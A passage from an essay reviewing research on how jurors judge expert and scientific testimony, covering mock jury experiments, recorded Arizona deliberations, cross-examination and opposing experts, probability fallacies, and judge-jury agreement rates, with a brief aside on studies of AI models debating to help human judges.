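Other mock jury research gives a more favourable picture of jurors. In *Blindfolding the Jury to Verdict Consequences* (1992), Diamond and Casper presented a complex price-fixing case in which the expert estimated damages with either a statistical model or a simpler, concrete comparison. They found that the complex testimony did not overpower jurors, who they say actively processed what they heard. So difficulty alone doesn't always make people give up on the content.

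### What mock jurors say to each other

Salerno and colleagues added deliberation and cross-examination. They reused the story of the worker and the PCBs, but their experts differed mainly in the quality of their research. One relied on a sound study of rats, and the other on a study with obvious flaws, including no control group. The experts had similar credentials and fees, and the researchers varied which side had the better study.

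The participants were 192 students in 32 juries of six. Each jury was meant to have three people who scored high and three who scored low on "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone likes to think hard. The theory predicts that people with low scores will rely more on peripheral cues.

Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half of the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. In those juries, deliberation moved individuals towards the better expert, whatever their need for cognition. In the other juries, deliberation moved people with a low need for cognition slightly away from him, but not those with a high need. The shift away just missed statistical significance. The lawyers' choice of questions may therefore influence which route jurors take.

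These effects were modest. On a 22-point scale of confidence in the better-supported verdict, individuals averaged 17.5 after deliberation if they had heard about the flaws and 16.5 if they had not. *Mock Jurors' Judgments About Opposing Scientific Experts* found instead that deliberation moved people towards the better expert, and that it helped those with a low need for cognition most, particularly when they had heard no cross-examination. We therefore cannot safely conclude that discussion misleads people who dislike hard thinking.

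The students' conversations are more informative. Salerno and colleagues divided them into 3,959 comments, 1,642 of them about the experts. About 80% of these concerned the content of the testimony, such as the missing control group. Another 14% were peripheral, and 3% explicitly rejected a peripheral cue, as when one student called the fees irrelevant because both experts had been paid. Only 71 comments, about 4% of those about the experts, mentioned credentials.

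The students discussed content far more than Cooper's results might suggest. But these experts had similar CVs, so there was little to say about which was more eminent. A lawyer had also just explained the weaker study's flaws to half of the juries, so some of the content those juries discussed was probably the lawyer's argument.

Peripheral comments, such as remarks about an expert's record, may have helped juries. The more of them a jury made relative to its other comments about the experts, the more likely it was to agree on the better-supported verdict. Salerno and colleagues' explanation is that jurors who understand the science must still persuade those who don't, and a remark about an expert's record may persuade them when one about control groups does not. In the juries that heard about the flaws, peripheral comments helped when they came from people who already favoured the better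 expert. However, the overall result only just reached statistical significance, and the paper's 95% confidence interval includes zero.

This finding makes it harder to separate deferring to an expert from reasoning on the merits. One juror may work out the answer from the evidence, then persuade another by attacking the opposing expert's motives. The verdict would then rest on good reasoning that only some jurors followed.

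### What real jurors remember

Interviews with real jurors also suggest that they consider both the expert and the testimony. Ivković and Hans interviewed fifty-five jurors from seven civil trials for *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003), and the jurors described weighing both "the messenger and the message". Critics often claim instead that jurors judge experts mainly by subjective characteristics.

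These were real trials, but such interviews are a weak guide to what decided a verdict. Jurors may also prefer not to admit that they trusted an expert because of his title. Their account is more believable because they admitted to judging the expert as well as the testimony, but it can't show how much each counted.

### What real jurors ask

The Arizona recordings don't depend on jurors' memories. In 1998, the state's supreme court allowed researchers to film civil trials in Tucson to evaluate a new rule that let jurors discuss the evidence before the trial ended. Cameras in the jury room recorded whenever at least two jurors were there. Over 95% of the jurors agreed to take part, but lawyers and their clients were more reluctant, so the researchers recorded only 22% of the eligible trials.

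Arizona also lets jurors submit written questions for witnesses. After each witness testifies, the judge asks whether jurors have questions, discusses them with the lawyers out of the jury's hearing, and reads out those the rules allow. *Juror Questions During Trial* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) analysed all 829 questions from the fifty filmed trials, including 197 that went unanswered. These questions show what jurors wanted to know while they were still hearing the evidence.

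In these trials, 122 experts testified in person, and jurors submitted 257 questions for them. Only 15 of the questions (5.8%) were about credentials or experience. Many were about other possible causes of an injury. One juror in a malpractice trial asked what else could have caused the damage and why the expert found those explanations less plausible. In a car accident case, a juror asked an engineer how he could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder without knowing the man's weight or how he was sitting.

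Diamond and colleagues report on fifteen trials in which the defendant admitted carelessness but disputed that it had injured anyone. In those trials, 31.8% of the questions to all witnesses were about causation, so these questions at least addressed an issue the juries had to decide. The paper doesn't give the share for questions to experts alone.

The largest group of questions, 42% of the total, involved what Diamond and colleagues call cross-checking, or comparing a witness's claim with something else. Jurors wanted to know whether an X-ray showed the injury that an expert said she could feel, or what test, beyond the patient's own word, had established a migraine. They seemed to prefer evidence that a witness with a stake in the case couldn't easily manipulate. Jurors can reason on the merits this way without knowing much science, since someone who can't read an X-ray can still see why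 it matters that nobody took one.

### What a question can show

Diamond and colleagues take the pattern of questions as a sign of central processing. The pattern is good evidence that at least some jurors were trying to understand the testimony, but weaker evidence that they succeeded or that credentials had little influence on them.

Jurors rarely needed to ask about credentials because, as Diamond and colleagues acknowledge, experts generally describe them at the start of their testimony. Ruth would have heard the name of the medical school before the professor discussed solvents. We would therefore expect few questions about credentials whether jurors ignored them or relied on them.

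Jurors asked over half of the experts no questions. Diamond and colleagues say that peripheral processing would be clearest if jurors asked experts nothing or asked only about their backgrounds. But silence is hard to interpret, because the testimony may have been clear, irrelevant to the jurors' main concern, or so confusing that nobody knew what to ask.

The questions also came from individual jurors, who did not sign them, so three curious jurors could make a whole jury look engaged when the others were not. One juror probably wrote eight of the sixty-nine questions the researchers classed as argumentative.

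A question about content is also evidence only of what a juror wanted to know. A juror who asked a psychologist what "reasonable psychological probability" meant had noticed a gap in his or her own understanding, which is a good start, but we can't tell from the question whether the answer filled that gap.

Recordings of jury deliberations provide a little evidence on this question. Jurors explicitly mentioned only 11% of their questions, though they often discussed the same subjects. In one malpractice trial, a man blamed his partial paralysis on nerve damage from a medical procedure, while the doctor's expert blamed an infection or some other illness. A juror asked how long paralysis takes to appear after nerve damage, and the doctor's expert said it would be immediate. The jurors returned to this point three times, decided that the timing didn't fit the man's claim, and found for the doctor.

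In this case, a question about content seems to have influenced the verdict, and the argument from timing was sensible. But the jurors, like Daniel, deferred to an expert about a fact and reasoned for themselves about what followed from it. The crucial medical fact came from the doctor's own expert, and if paralysis can develop slowly, their reasoning led them to the wrong conclusion.

Diamond and colleagues similarly caution that jurors' interest in the content doesn't prove that the answers to their questions decided the case, and that a juror who asks about one issue may base their decision on another.

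The mock juries' verdicts are another reason not to treat discussion of content as proof of understanding. Although 80% of the students' comments about the experts concerned content, only thirteen of the thirty-two juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. The rest chose the other verdict or failed to agree within half an hour. This figure should be treated with some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the students' individual verdicts, which on average clearly favoured the better expert. Still, the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court* also concludes that juries evaluate the quality of expert evidence poorly, as do judges and lawyers.

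### How both findings can be true

The PCB experiment and the Arizona recordings measure different things. Cooper and colleagues changed an expert's CV and counted votes, while Diamond and colleagues counted jurors' questions in trials where the CVs were fixed. Imagine a juror who asks a toxicologist three questions about a study of rats and understands two of the answers. She can't judge the third point herself, so she trusts the more distinguished expert on it, and that decides her vote. A researcher would record three questions about content and none about credentials, even though the juror would have voted the other way if the experts had swapped CVs.

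Real and mock jurors look much more alike when researchers measure similar things. Credentials made up about 4% of the students' comments about experts and about 6% of the Arizona jurors' questions to them. Comments and questions are not identical, but few of either concerned credentials. The studies therefore seem to conflict mostly because some measured what jurors talk about and others measured what changes their votes.

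The cases also differed in difficulty. Twenty-six of the fifty Arizona trials were about motor vehicle accidents, and only four were about medical malpractice. The researchers excluded trials they expected to last more than twelve days, and when juries awarded money, the median amount was $25,500. Most people can roughly follow a doctor's explanation of a stiff neck, so the two-route theory predicts that jurors in such trials will attend to content. The Arizona findings are consistent with the theory and with Cooper's results for plain testimony.

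Jurors in real trials also have more evidence to judge experts by. The PCB video showed people two scientists and very little else. The Arizona jurors saw the injured person and often had photographs, medical records or other witnesses to compare with an expert's claims. Diamond and Salerno describe jurors as building the most plausible account of what happened from incomplete and conflicting testimony. Jurors who can check an expert's claims against the rest of that account have less need to rely on credentials.

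Experts in the real trials may also have differed less in their credentials. Both sides called live experts in only twenty-four of the fifty trials, so in the other twenty-six jurors had no opposing expert's CV to compare. Even when both sides called experts, two local doctors may have had similar credentials.

The evidence from real jurors deserves more weight than the evidence from mock jurors for ordinary injury trials, and it suggests that most juries seriously try to judge what experts say. The Arizona recordings are much less reassuring about trials that depend on difficult science, because few of the filmed cases were of that kind. Most of the evidence about those trials comes from mock jurors, and it gives some reason to think an expert's CV can change the verdict.

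## Recognising weak research, and what an opposing expert changes

Jurors who concentrate on what an expert says can still fail to notice that the research behind it is poor. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court assumed that if a judge admitted bad science, the jury would see what was wrong with it once the other side cross-examined the expert or called one of its own. Psychologists have tested that assumption for about thirty years, mostly on mock jurors.

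### Scepticism and sensitivity

Suppose 60% of mock jurors side with an expert when his study is sound, and 50% do when it is flawed. A second group also hears an opposing expert attack the study. If support falls to 40% for the sound study and 30% for the flawed one, the opposing expert has made jurors more sceptical in general, so they give less weight to expert evidence regardless of its quality. If support stays at 60% for the sound study and falls to 25% for the flawed one, he has made jurors more sensitive, so they distinguish much better between good and bad research.

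| What the opposing expert does | Side with a sound study | Side with a flawed study | Correct decisions if half the studies are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Adds general scepticism | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Adds sensitivity | 60% | 25% | 67.5% |

A juror's decision counts as correct if they accept a sound study or reject a flawed one. General scepticism doesn't improve accuracy in this example, because jurors reject more flawed studies but also more sound ones. It would help if most expert evidence were flawed. With four flawed studies in every five, sceptical jurors would be right 64% of the time instead of 52%, but their accuracy would fall from 58% to 46% if four in every five were sound. The value of a sceptical jury therefore depends on how much flawed research judges allow in court.

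An experiment can tell the two effects apart only if it varies both the quality of the research and whether anyone rebuts it. Some studies cited in favour of opposing experts vary only the rebuttal.

### Which flaws people notice

A study of printers and kidney disease could be flawed in several ways. If the researchers examined only printers who used the solvent, they would have no control group, so they could not tell how many of those printers would have fallen ill anyway. If the solvent users were older than the other printers, age would be a confound, meaning another difference between the groups that could explain the result. If the diagnosing doctors knew which printers had used the solvent, they might look harder for kidney disease in those printers, a form of experimenter bias.

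In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008) tested whether 248 people eligible for jury service noticed these three flaws. Each read a summary of a case in which an expert described either a valid study or a version of it with one of the flaws. The participants thought less of the evidence when the control group was missing, but not when the study had a confound or a biased experimenter. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) repeated the comparison with 223 people and a simulated child sexual abuse case, and again only the missing control group lowered their ratings.

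Many jurors may miss even that flaw. In her overview for the Association for Psychological Science, Margaret Bull Kovera, one of the psychologists behind this research, includes missing control groups among the flaws jurors have failed to recognise. Hans cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group, so on a typical jury of twelve perhaps seven people could.

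A confound is probably harder to spot because jurors have to think of it themselves. Anyone who knows what a control group is can see that a study lacks one, but a comparison of two groups of printers gives no sign that age might matter. Daniel easily understood the point about age, but only after the professor had made it. Jurors who have difficulty finding flaws themselves may therefore still understand them fairly well once someone explains them.

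People also look harder for flaws in research whose findings they dislike. Hans describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and reading both left the two sides further apart. In later research, law students and state judges also rated evidence about the death penalty more highly when it matched their attitudes. A juror who sympathises with the sick printer might accept a weak study that he would have criticised if the company had offered it.

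### Noticing quality without using it

Noticing that one study is better than another may not affect people's decisions. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people short fictional criminal cases, each with a summary of memory research that cast doubt on the evidence against the suspect. The research had either about ten participants or about a thousand.

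Laypeople had more confidence in the findings of large studies than small ones, averaging 68 and 53 on a 100-point scale in one experiment, and 65 and 54 in another. But the size of the study had no detectable effect on how guilty they thought the suspect was. People with doctorates distinguished more sharply between large and small studies, with averages of 70 and 43 in the first experiment, but their judgments of guilt didn't reliably change either. Unlike laypeople, people with doctorates also had more confidence in replications and in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, than in a single original study.

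This result has a more charitable explanation than a failure to use good evidence. The research showed, for example, that suggestive questions can distort people's memories, but it couldn't show that they had distorted the memory of the witness in the case. A participant could trust the study completely and still not know whether the suspect was guilty, much as a juror could accept that a solvent causes kidney disease but doubt that it harmed a particular printer. The average ratings of guilt were close to 50, so participants seem to have been unsure. They also read very short summaries and never deliberated. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about experiments that measure only how highly people rate a study, because jurors can change their opinion of the research without changing their verdict.

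### What jurors assume the judge has checked

Jurors may also be less critical of research because they hear it in court. N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks studied whether people assume that a judge has already vetted any expert evidence they hear, which they called the gatekeeper effect. An article quoted in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* reports that mock jurors criticised scientific evidence less when they reviewed it in a trial than outside one. The article suggests that jurors assumed the evidence was valid because a court had admitted it.

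That assumption depends on judges being good at screening research, and experiments suggest that many are not. In an experiment published in 2000, Kovera and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's study in a sexual harassment case. They varied whether the study had a control group, a confound or a risk of experimenter bias. The study's quality made no difference to the judges' decisions. In another experiment, published in 2019, judges were about as willing to admit testimony based on an unreliable intelligence test as on a reliable one.

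Lawyers did no better. When Kovera and her colleagues gave lawyers the same harassment case, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the expert, whatever the quality of the study. Few planned to ask about flaws in the study's design during cross-examination, and they questioned the good study's design as often as the bad ones'.

The judges and lawyers responded to written materials, and in a real case each side might hire a scientist to help prepare its arguments. But if the pattern holds in court, a judge may admit a weak study expecting the jury to evaluate it, and the jurors may then trust the study because the judge admitted it.

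### Cross-examination

Cross-examination helps with some flaws in research but not others. In an experiment that Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert published in 1999, undergraduates judged a hostile work environment case in which an expert relied on her research. Some versions of the research had poor construct validity, meaning it did not measure what it was supposed to measure. A study of kidney disease would have this problem if it counted complaints of back pain instead of testing kidneys. Hans reports that cross-examination did not make the students more sensitive to the quality of the research.

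Later experiments had mixed results. In 2015 Kovera and a colleague found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped mock jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group. In the 2019 experiment that also involved judges, cross-examination did not help jurors see that a psychological test was unreliable. A missing control group is again the easier flaw to expose, because a lawyer can point it out in one question and jurors can see at once why it matters. To show that a test is unreliable, a lawyer first has to teach jurors what reliability means, using only questions to a hostile witness.

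The student juries that Salerno and colleagues studied provide a more encouraging result. Students rated both experts' credibility on a six-point scale, so we can tell whether hearing about the flaws in the weaker study made them more sceptical of both experts or more sensitive to the difference between them. Among students who heard a lawyer point out those flaws, the average rating of the expert with the sound study rose from 4.52 before deliberation to 5.07 afterwards, while that of the expert with the flawed study fell from 4.45 to 3.52. This pattern indicates sensitivity. Where the lawyers asked only about credentials, fees and past testimony, the two experts ended much closer together, at 4.76 and 4.36.

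But the lawyers in this experiment criticised only the methods of the flawed study. A real lawyer facing an expert with a sound study would look for something wrong with that too, as Kovera's attorneys did. Every rat study has flaws, and an expert can be made to concede that results in rats may not apply to people. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the difference between the experts would remain if both sides attacked each other's methods equally hard.

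### When the other side calls an expert

An opposing expert has an advantage over a cross-examining lawyer, because the expert can explain what is wrong with a study instead of trying to draw it out of a reluctant witness. In a 2008 experiment that Hans describes, Lora Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert makes jurors more sensitive to the quality of research. Community members read about a criminal trial in which the defence expert relied on either good or poor research. Some read no reply to him, while others read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the methods behind the defence expert's research.

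The opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good. Jurors returned more guilty verdicts whenever an opposing expert appeared, whether or not that expert discussed methods. Hans notes that they did recognise the difference between good and poor research. The opposing expert did not make them better at judging it. This is the pattern in which support falls from 60% and 50% to 40% and 30%.

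Levett's dissertation, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, describes three further studies of why the safeguard fails. One explanation from her joint research with Kovera, given in Kovera's overview, is that the disagreement itself led jurors to doubt that scientists generally accepted the research, and they then doubted both experts. That inference is sensible when two scientists picked at random disagree, but poor in court, where a lawyer can find someone to disagree with almost anything.

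Kovera reports one exception. In an experiment published in 2015, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors how each flaw in the study undermined its conclusion. This made jurors more sensitive to the study's quality. The content of a rebuttal can therefore matter, but mentioning a flaw without explaining it doesn't seem to be enough. Tutorials and checklists are other attempts to give jurors that explanation.

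### Neutralising an expert and correcting an error

In experiments on forensic evidence, opposing experts seem to work much better. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults eligible for jury service a mock robbery trial in which the prosecution's expert said a fingerprint from the crime scene was the defendant's. According to CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from the research centre that funded the study, 24% voted to convict when there was no fingerprint evidence, compared with 76% when they heard the prosecution's expert and no reply.

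The defence then called one of three experts. The conviction rate fell to 58% when the expert explained that fingerprint comparison is subjective and carries a risk of error, to 38% when the expert had examined the print himself and found it too poor to compare, and to 32% when the expert said the print could not be the defendant's. The prosecution's expert had added 52 percentage points to the conviction rate, and these rebuttals removed about 35%, 73% and 85% of that increase.

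These results don't necessarily conflict with Levett and Kovera's, although Hans contrasts the two. In both experiments, an opposing expert reduced the weight that people gave to the first one. Levett and Kovera also varied whether the first expert's research was sound, so they could see that the opposing expert damaged good evidence too. Mitchell and Garrett gave every group with fingerprint evidence the same prosecution testimony, so their experiment shows that a rebuttal can neutralise an expert, but not whether it would do less damage to an expert who was right.

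The expert who denied that the fingerprint came from the defendant would cut the conviction rate by more than half even if he was wrong. If he was right, his testimony would correct a serious mistake. People in the experiment had little means of telling whether he was right, so it was reasonable for them to treat the two experts as cancelling each other out. But this also allows a mistaken or dishonest expert to cancel out a correct one.

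Explaining how fingerprint examiners can go wrong taught people the most about the method but had the smallest effect. People may have accepted the warning and still thought that the examiner was probably right, and a general warning about error is less relevant to guilt than a claim about the print in the case. Still, the result gives lawyers a reason to prefer an expert who offers a contrary conclusion over one who explains the science.

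People's estimates of guilt also varied with which mistake they thought was worse. After hearing that the print was too poor to compare, people who thought a false conviction worse than a false acquittal put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 55% on average, while those who thought a false acquittal worse put it at 69%. Such attitudes may properly affect how much proof a person demands before convicting, but they have no bearing on whether a fingerprint is legible.

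Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich (2024) tested a rebuttal more like the explanation of fingerprint error. According to Hans, their defence expert described research on the limitations of matching bullets or cartridge cases to a gun, and this reduced the effect of the prosecution's firearms examiner. CSAFE says that the public typically thinks fingerprint experts are infallible. If jurors think the same of firearms examiners, some general scepticism would make their judgements more accurate, but it would make them less accurate about an expert they already judged correctly.

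Neutralising the opposing expert also helps a defendant with a weak scientific case much more than a plaintiff with one, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof and loses if the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced. A company defending a weak case can therefore do well without persuading the jury that its own expert is right.

Opposing experts can still help jurors. Hans recounts an asbestos trial, one of the thirteen complex trials that Lempert reviewed, in which the plaintiffs' expert said that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The defence called nobody to explain that it affects people differently. The jurors expected every plaintiff to become as ill as the worst affected, and awarded damages on that basis. Unlike the mock jury studies, this case involved a real verdict. An opposing expert could have corrected the jury's error by telling it a fact it didn't know,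 which may be easier than persuading it that a study is unsound.

### Turning a probability round

Some errors are hard to correct because the wrong answer feels obviously right. The best known error involves the random match probability, the chance that a person or object picked at random would match a trace. Hans explains that when an expert puts this chance at 1%, people tend to conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty. In criminal cases, lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy.

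In a civil example, a van hits a cyclist and drives off, leaving a fleck of paint on her bicycle. She sues the owner of a van whose paint matches. An expert testifies that only 1% of vans have this paint, and her lawyer wrongly tells the jury that this means there is a 99% chance she has sued the right owner.

Suppose that 10,000 vans operate in the area, that one of them hit her, and that nothing else connects the defendant's van with the accident. The van that hit her matches the paint, but so do about 100 of the others. The defendant owns one of roughly 101 matching vans, so the chance that his van hit her is about 1%. The lawyer took the chance that a van that didn't hit her would match and presented it as the chance that a matching van didn't hit her.

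Other evidence can change the answer. If a camera shows that the van came from a depot with only fifty vans, we would expect an average of 0.49 coincidental matches among the other forty-nine. The chance that the defendant's van hit her is then 1 divided by 1.49, or about 67%, and she should win. She should win whenever the other evidence narrows the search to 100 vans or fewer. The lawyer's figure of 99% would be right only if the other evidence alone made it 50% likely that the defendant's van hit her.

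The defendant's lawyer can make the opposite mistake by telling the jury to ignore the paint because a hundred other vans have it. But the match has reduced the possible vans from 10,000 to about 101, so it is strong evidence even though it can't prove the case alone.

Jurors in toxic injury trials may meet the same error, which here is to conclude that a chemical is 95% likely to be harmful because a study of it found a statistically significant result. Scientists often call a result significant if it would appear less than 5% of the time when a chemical is harmless. Suppose researchers test 100 solvents, of which ten damage kidneys, and their studies detect eight of those ten. About 5% of the ninety harmless solvents, or four or five, will also produce a significant result by chance, so only about 64% of the solvents with significant results are harmful. If only two of the 100 were harmful,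 the figure would be about 25%, and a plaintiff who relied on such a study alone should lose.

An expert can also make the same number seem more or less impressive by phrasing it differently. Hans reports that people find a match more impressive when the chance of a coincidence is given as 0.001 than when it is given as 1 in 1,000. The second version may make them think of the other people who would match. Jurors do distinguish between higher and lower match probabilities, but they have trouble combining the number with everything else they know. Two experts who each present only the half of the calculation that favours their side won't help them do it.

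### Experiments with right answers

Because a lawsuit has no known correct verdict, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used maths problems from the SAT, an American university entrance test, instead. Participants had sixty seconds to choose between two answers. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

For each problem, the researchers picked two participants to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned money for every listener who answered correctly, and the other for every listener who answered wrongly. Both could lie. Listeners knew that the experts had opposite interests, but not which one earned money from correct answers. In the basic version, each expert could only recommend an answer. In other versions, the experts exchanged reasons and could reply to each other,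 or had to pay a fine if they lied.

The table gives estimates of what listeners earned per problem, in cents. Someone who guessed every time would earn nothing on average. One estimate, 53 cents, exceeds the maximum of 50 because it comes from a statistical model.

| What listeners had to go on | Lower maths scores | Higher maths scores | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
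| Two recommendations | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Recommendations with reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Recommendations, $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Recommendations, $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |

People with lower maths scores, who most needed help, did no better when two experts contradicted each other without giving reasons. They earned 7 cents, against 9 cents with no experts. When the experts gave reasons, this group earned 27 cents. If they answered every problem, 7 cents corresponds to being right 57% of the time, and 27 cents to about 77%. This is encouraging for trials, where experts have to do more than state a conclusion.

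But reasons helped only on the easy problems. On the hard ones, listeners earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without them. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the explanations were too difficult to follow or that the experts resorted to accusing each other of lying. The earlier argument about Brewer also depended on whether a technical dispute is simple enough to teach.

Fines also worked on the hard problems. Even a $1 fine raised earnings to 36 cents, although a successful liar could make up to $5.50. But courts can't easily copy this. The experts facing these fines knew the right answer, so an expert who recommended the wrong one was lying. Opposing experts in a trial may both believe what they say, and a penalty for perjury doesn't deter honest mistakes or misleading emphasis.

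Some of the paper's other conclusions need caution. Boudreau and McCubbins say that reasons closed the gap between people with lower and higher maths scores, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant. But the gap was still 11 cents when experts had to pay to give reasons, compared with 12 cents when they gave only recommendations. People with lower scores clearly did better, but the experiment was too imprecise to show that they had caught up. The researchers also classified problems as hard because the group without experts did badly on them. Another group would probably have done somewhat better on the same problems even without experts, so part of the rise from 2 to 13 cents may be chance.

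The participants were also unusually good at maths. The "unsophisticated" half scored between the 27th and 87th percentiles nationally, so some were better at maths than most people a court would summon. A typical jury might find more of the problems hard and benefit less from the reasons.

AI researchers have run similar experiments in which language models play the rival experts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they could not read, while two models that could read it argued for different answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The models could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so a model could not pass off an invented quotation as real. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and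 colleagues tested disputed factual claims about COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. People who heard two models argue opposite sides judged the claims about ten percentage points more accurately than people who heard only one model. The gain was about fifteen points for people who began with mainstream views and about five for sceptics. Both results are better than those for bare recommendations in the maths experiment, but a story is much easier to understand than a hard maths problem once someone quotes the right passage. Neither experiment shows that debate would help as much when people can't follow the evidence even after seeing it.

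## Checking verdicts against judges and against physicians

Boudreau and McCubbins could score their listeners because maths problems have known answers. Lawsuits rarely do, so anyone measuring how well juries perform must first decide what counts as a good verdict.

A verdict is true if it matches what happened, for example if the jury finds that a solvent caused a printer's kidney disease and it did. It is competent if people who understood the evidence and followed the law could reasonably have reached it. A verdict can be one without being the other. Suppose a hundred printers sue, and the evidence shows a one in three chance for each that the solvent made him ill. A competent jury would rule against all hundred, because none has met the preponderance standard, and about thirty-three of those verdicts would be false.

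Competence is the fairer test of a jury but is harder to observe, because someone has to judge what the evidence supported. When the evidence is nearly balanced, two competent juries can return opposite verdicts.

Richard Lempert reviewed thirteen complex trials and judged the verdicts himself. Hans reports that he rated eleven as highly or moderately defensible and the other two as low in defensibility. He put much of the blame for the weaker verdicts on people other than the jurors. In the asbestos trial, the defence never explained that the disease varies from patient to patient. In a case about polluted groundwater, the jurors asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant and got a confusing reply. They guessed wrongly and gave inconsistent answers, and their decision did not stand. Lempert's ratings are fairly reassuring, but they are one scholar's opinion of a few trials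 that scholars or journalists had already chosen to write about.

Larger studies compare jury verdicts with the opinions of judges who watched the same trials, or of physicians who reviewed the same medical care. In a few toxic injury disputes, verdicts can also be checked against research published later.

### How often judges agree with juries

For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked judges how they would have decided cases that juries were deciding. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, their survey covered 8,000 civil and criminal trials around the United States. Judge and jury agreed on who should win in 78% of the civil trials and 78% of the criminal trials.

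*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the criminal part of the survey with 318 trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. The judge and jury agreed in 75% of them.

| Trials | Both for the plaintiff or prosecution | Both for the defendant | Only the jury for the plaintiff or prosecution | Only the judge for the plaintiff or prosecution | Agreement |
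|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil, 1950s | 47% | 31% | 12% | 10% | 78% |
| Criminal, 1950s | 64% | 14% | 3% | 19% | 78% |
| Criminal, 2000–01 | 62% | 13% | 6% | 19% | 75% |

In the criminal rows, the researchers counted each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal. In the newer study, local agreement rates varied widely around the average, from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix.

In civil trials, juries sided with the plaintiff against the judge's view 12% of the time and with the defendant against the judge's view 10% of the time. This near-even split is hard to reconcile with the common complaint that juries give money to anyone who is hurt. In criminal trials, most disagreements were cases in which the judge would have convicted and the jury did not.

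A judge and a jury who ignored the evidence would still agree some of the time. In the civil trials, the judges favoured the plaintiff in 57% of cases and the juries in 59%. If they had reached those totals by drawing lots, they would have agreed in about 51% of trials (about 34% for the plaintiff and 18% for the defendant, before rounding). Real agreement was 27 percentage points higher, out of a possible 49, or about 55% of the possible improvement over chance. The same calculation gives 43% for the criminal trials of the 1950s and 36% for the newer ones. The 78% agreement in the civil trials is therefore more impressive than the 78% in the 1950s criminal trials, because judges and juries both convict most defendants and would often agree by chance.

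In another civil study, which Diamond and Salerno describe, judges in 125 jury trials rated which side the evidence favoured. Where the judges thought it favoured the plaintiff, juries found for the plaintiff in 81% of the cases against individuals and 88% of those against businesses. Where the judges thought it favoured the defendant, juries found for the defendant in 60% of the cases against individuals and 69% of those against businesses. Juries thus agreed with judges somewhat less often when the judges favoured the defendant. In Kalven and Zeisel's civil cases, too, juries agreed with 82% of the judges' choices for plaintiffs but only 72% of their choices for defendants.

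### What 78% can mean

It is tempting to read 78% agreement as 78% accuracy. That would be correct only if the judges never made a mistake.

Suppose every trial has one right verdict, and judges and juries make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong. If each is right 87% of the time, both are right in about 76% of trials and both are wrong in about 2%, so they agree in about 78%. The agreement rate is about the same if one is right 95% of the time and the other 81%, regardless of which is more accurate, so it can't show whether judges or juries are better.

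Judges' and juries' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. Judge and jury watch the same witnesses and hear the same lawyers, so an expert who is persuasive but wrong may mislead both. In *Wells*, the experts who misled Judge Shoob might well have misled a jury too.

For a given rate of agreement, judge and jury are less accurate the more often they are both wrong. They disagree in 22% of trials, and in each of those exactly one of them is right. Their average accuracy is therefore 89% minus the share of all trials in which both are wrong. They average 79% if both are wrong in one trial in ten, and 69% if both are wrong in one in five. So the two could average at most 89%, but the agreement rate sets no useful minimum. To set one, we would have to know how often both are wrong, and we can't learn that by comparing their verdicts with each other.

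Assuming that every trial has one right verdict may also understate how well judges and juries do. Hans says that they disagree largely in cases where the evidence is ambiguous enough to justify either verdict. In such cases, neither is mistaken. Parties also settle many disputes whose outcome is obvious, so close cases are probably overrepresented at trial. Both points suggest that 78% agreement is better than it looks, at least for ordinary cases.

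### Whether agreement falls when the evidence is hard

If technical evidence confused jurors but not judges, the two should disagree more often in complex trials. Researchers have looked for this several times and mostly have not found it. Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries disagreed about as often in difficult cases as in easy ones. According to Hans and to Diamond and Salerno, Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod reported in 1994 that complexity had no effect on agreement in the real trials they studied.

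Eisenberg and colleagues asked judges and jurors to rate how complex the evidence was on a seven-point scale. The table groups the trials by those ratings, using each jury's average rating.

| Complexity of the evidence | Agreement, using the judge's rating | Agreement, using the jury's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 131 of 172 (76%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Medium | 84 of 104 (81%) | 161 of 214 (75%) |
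| High | 7 of 13 (54%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |

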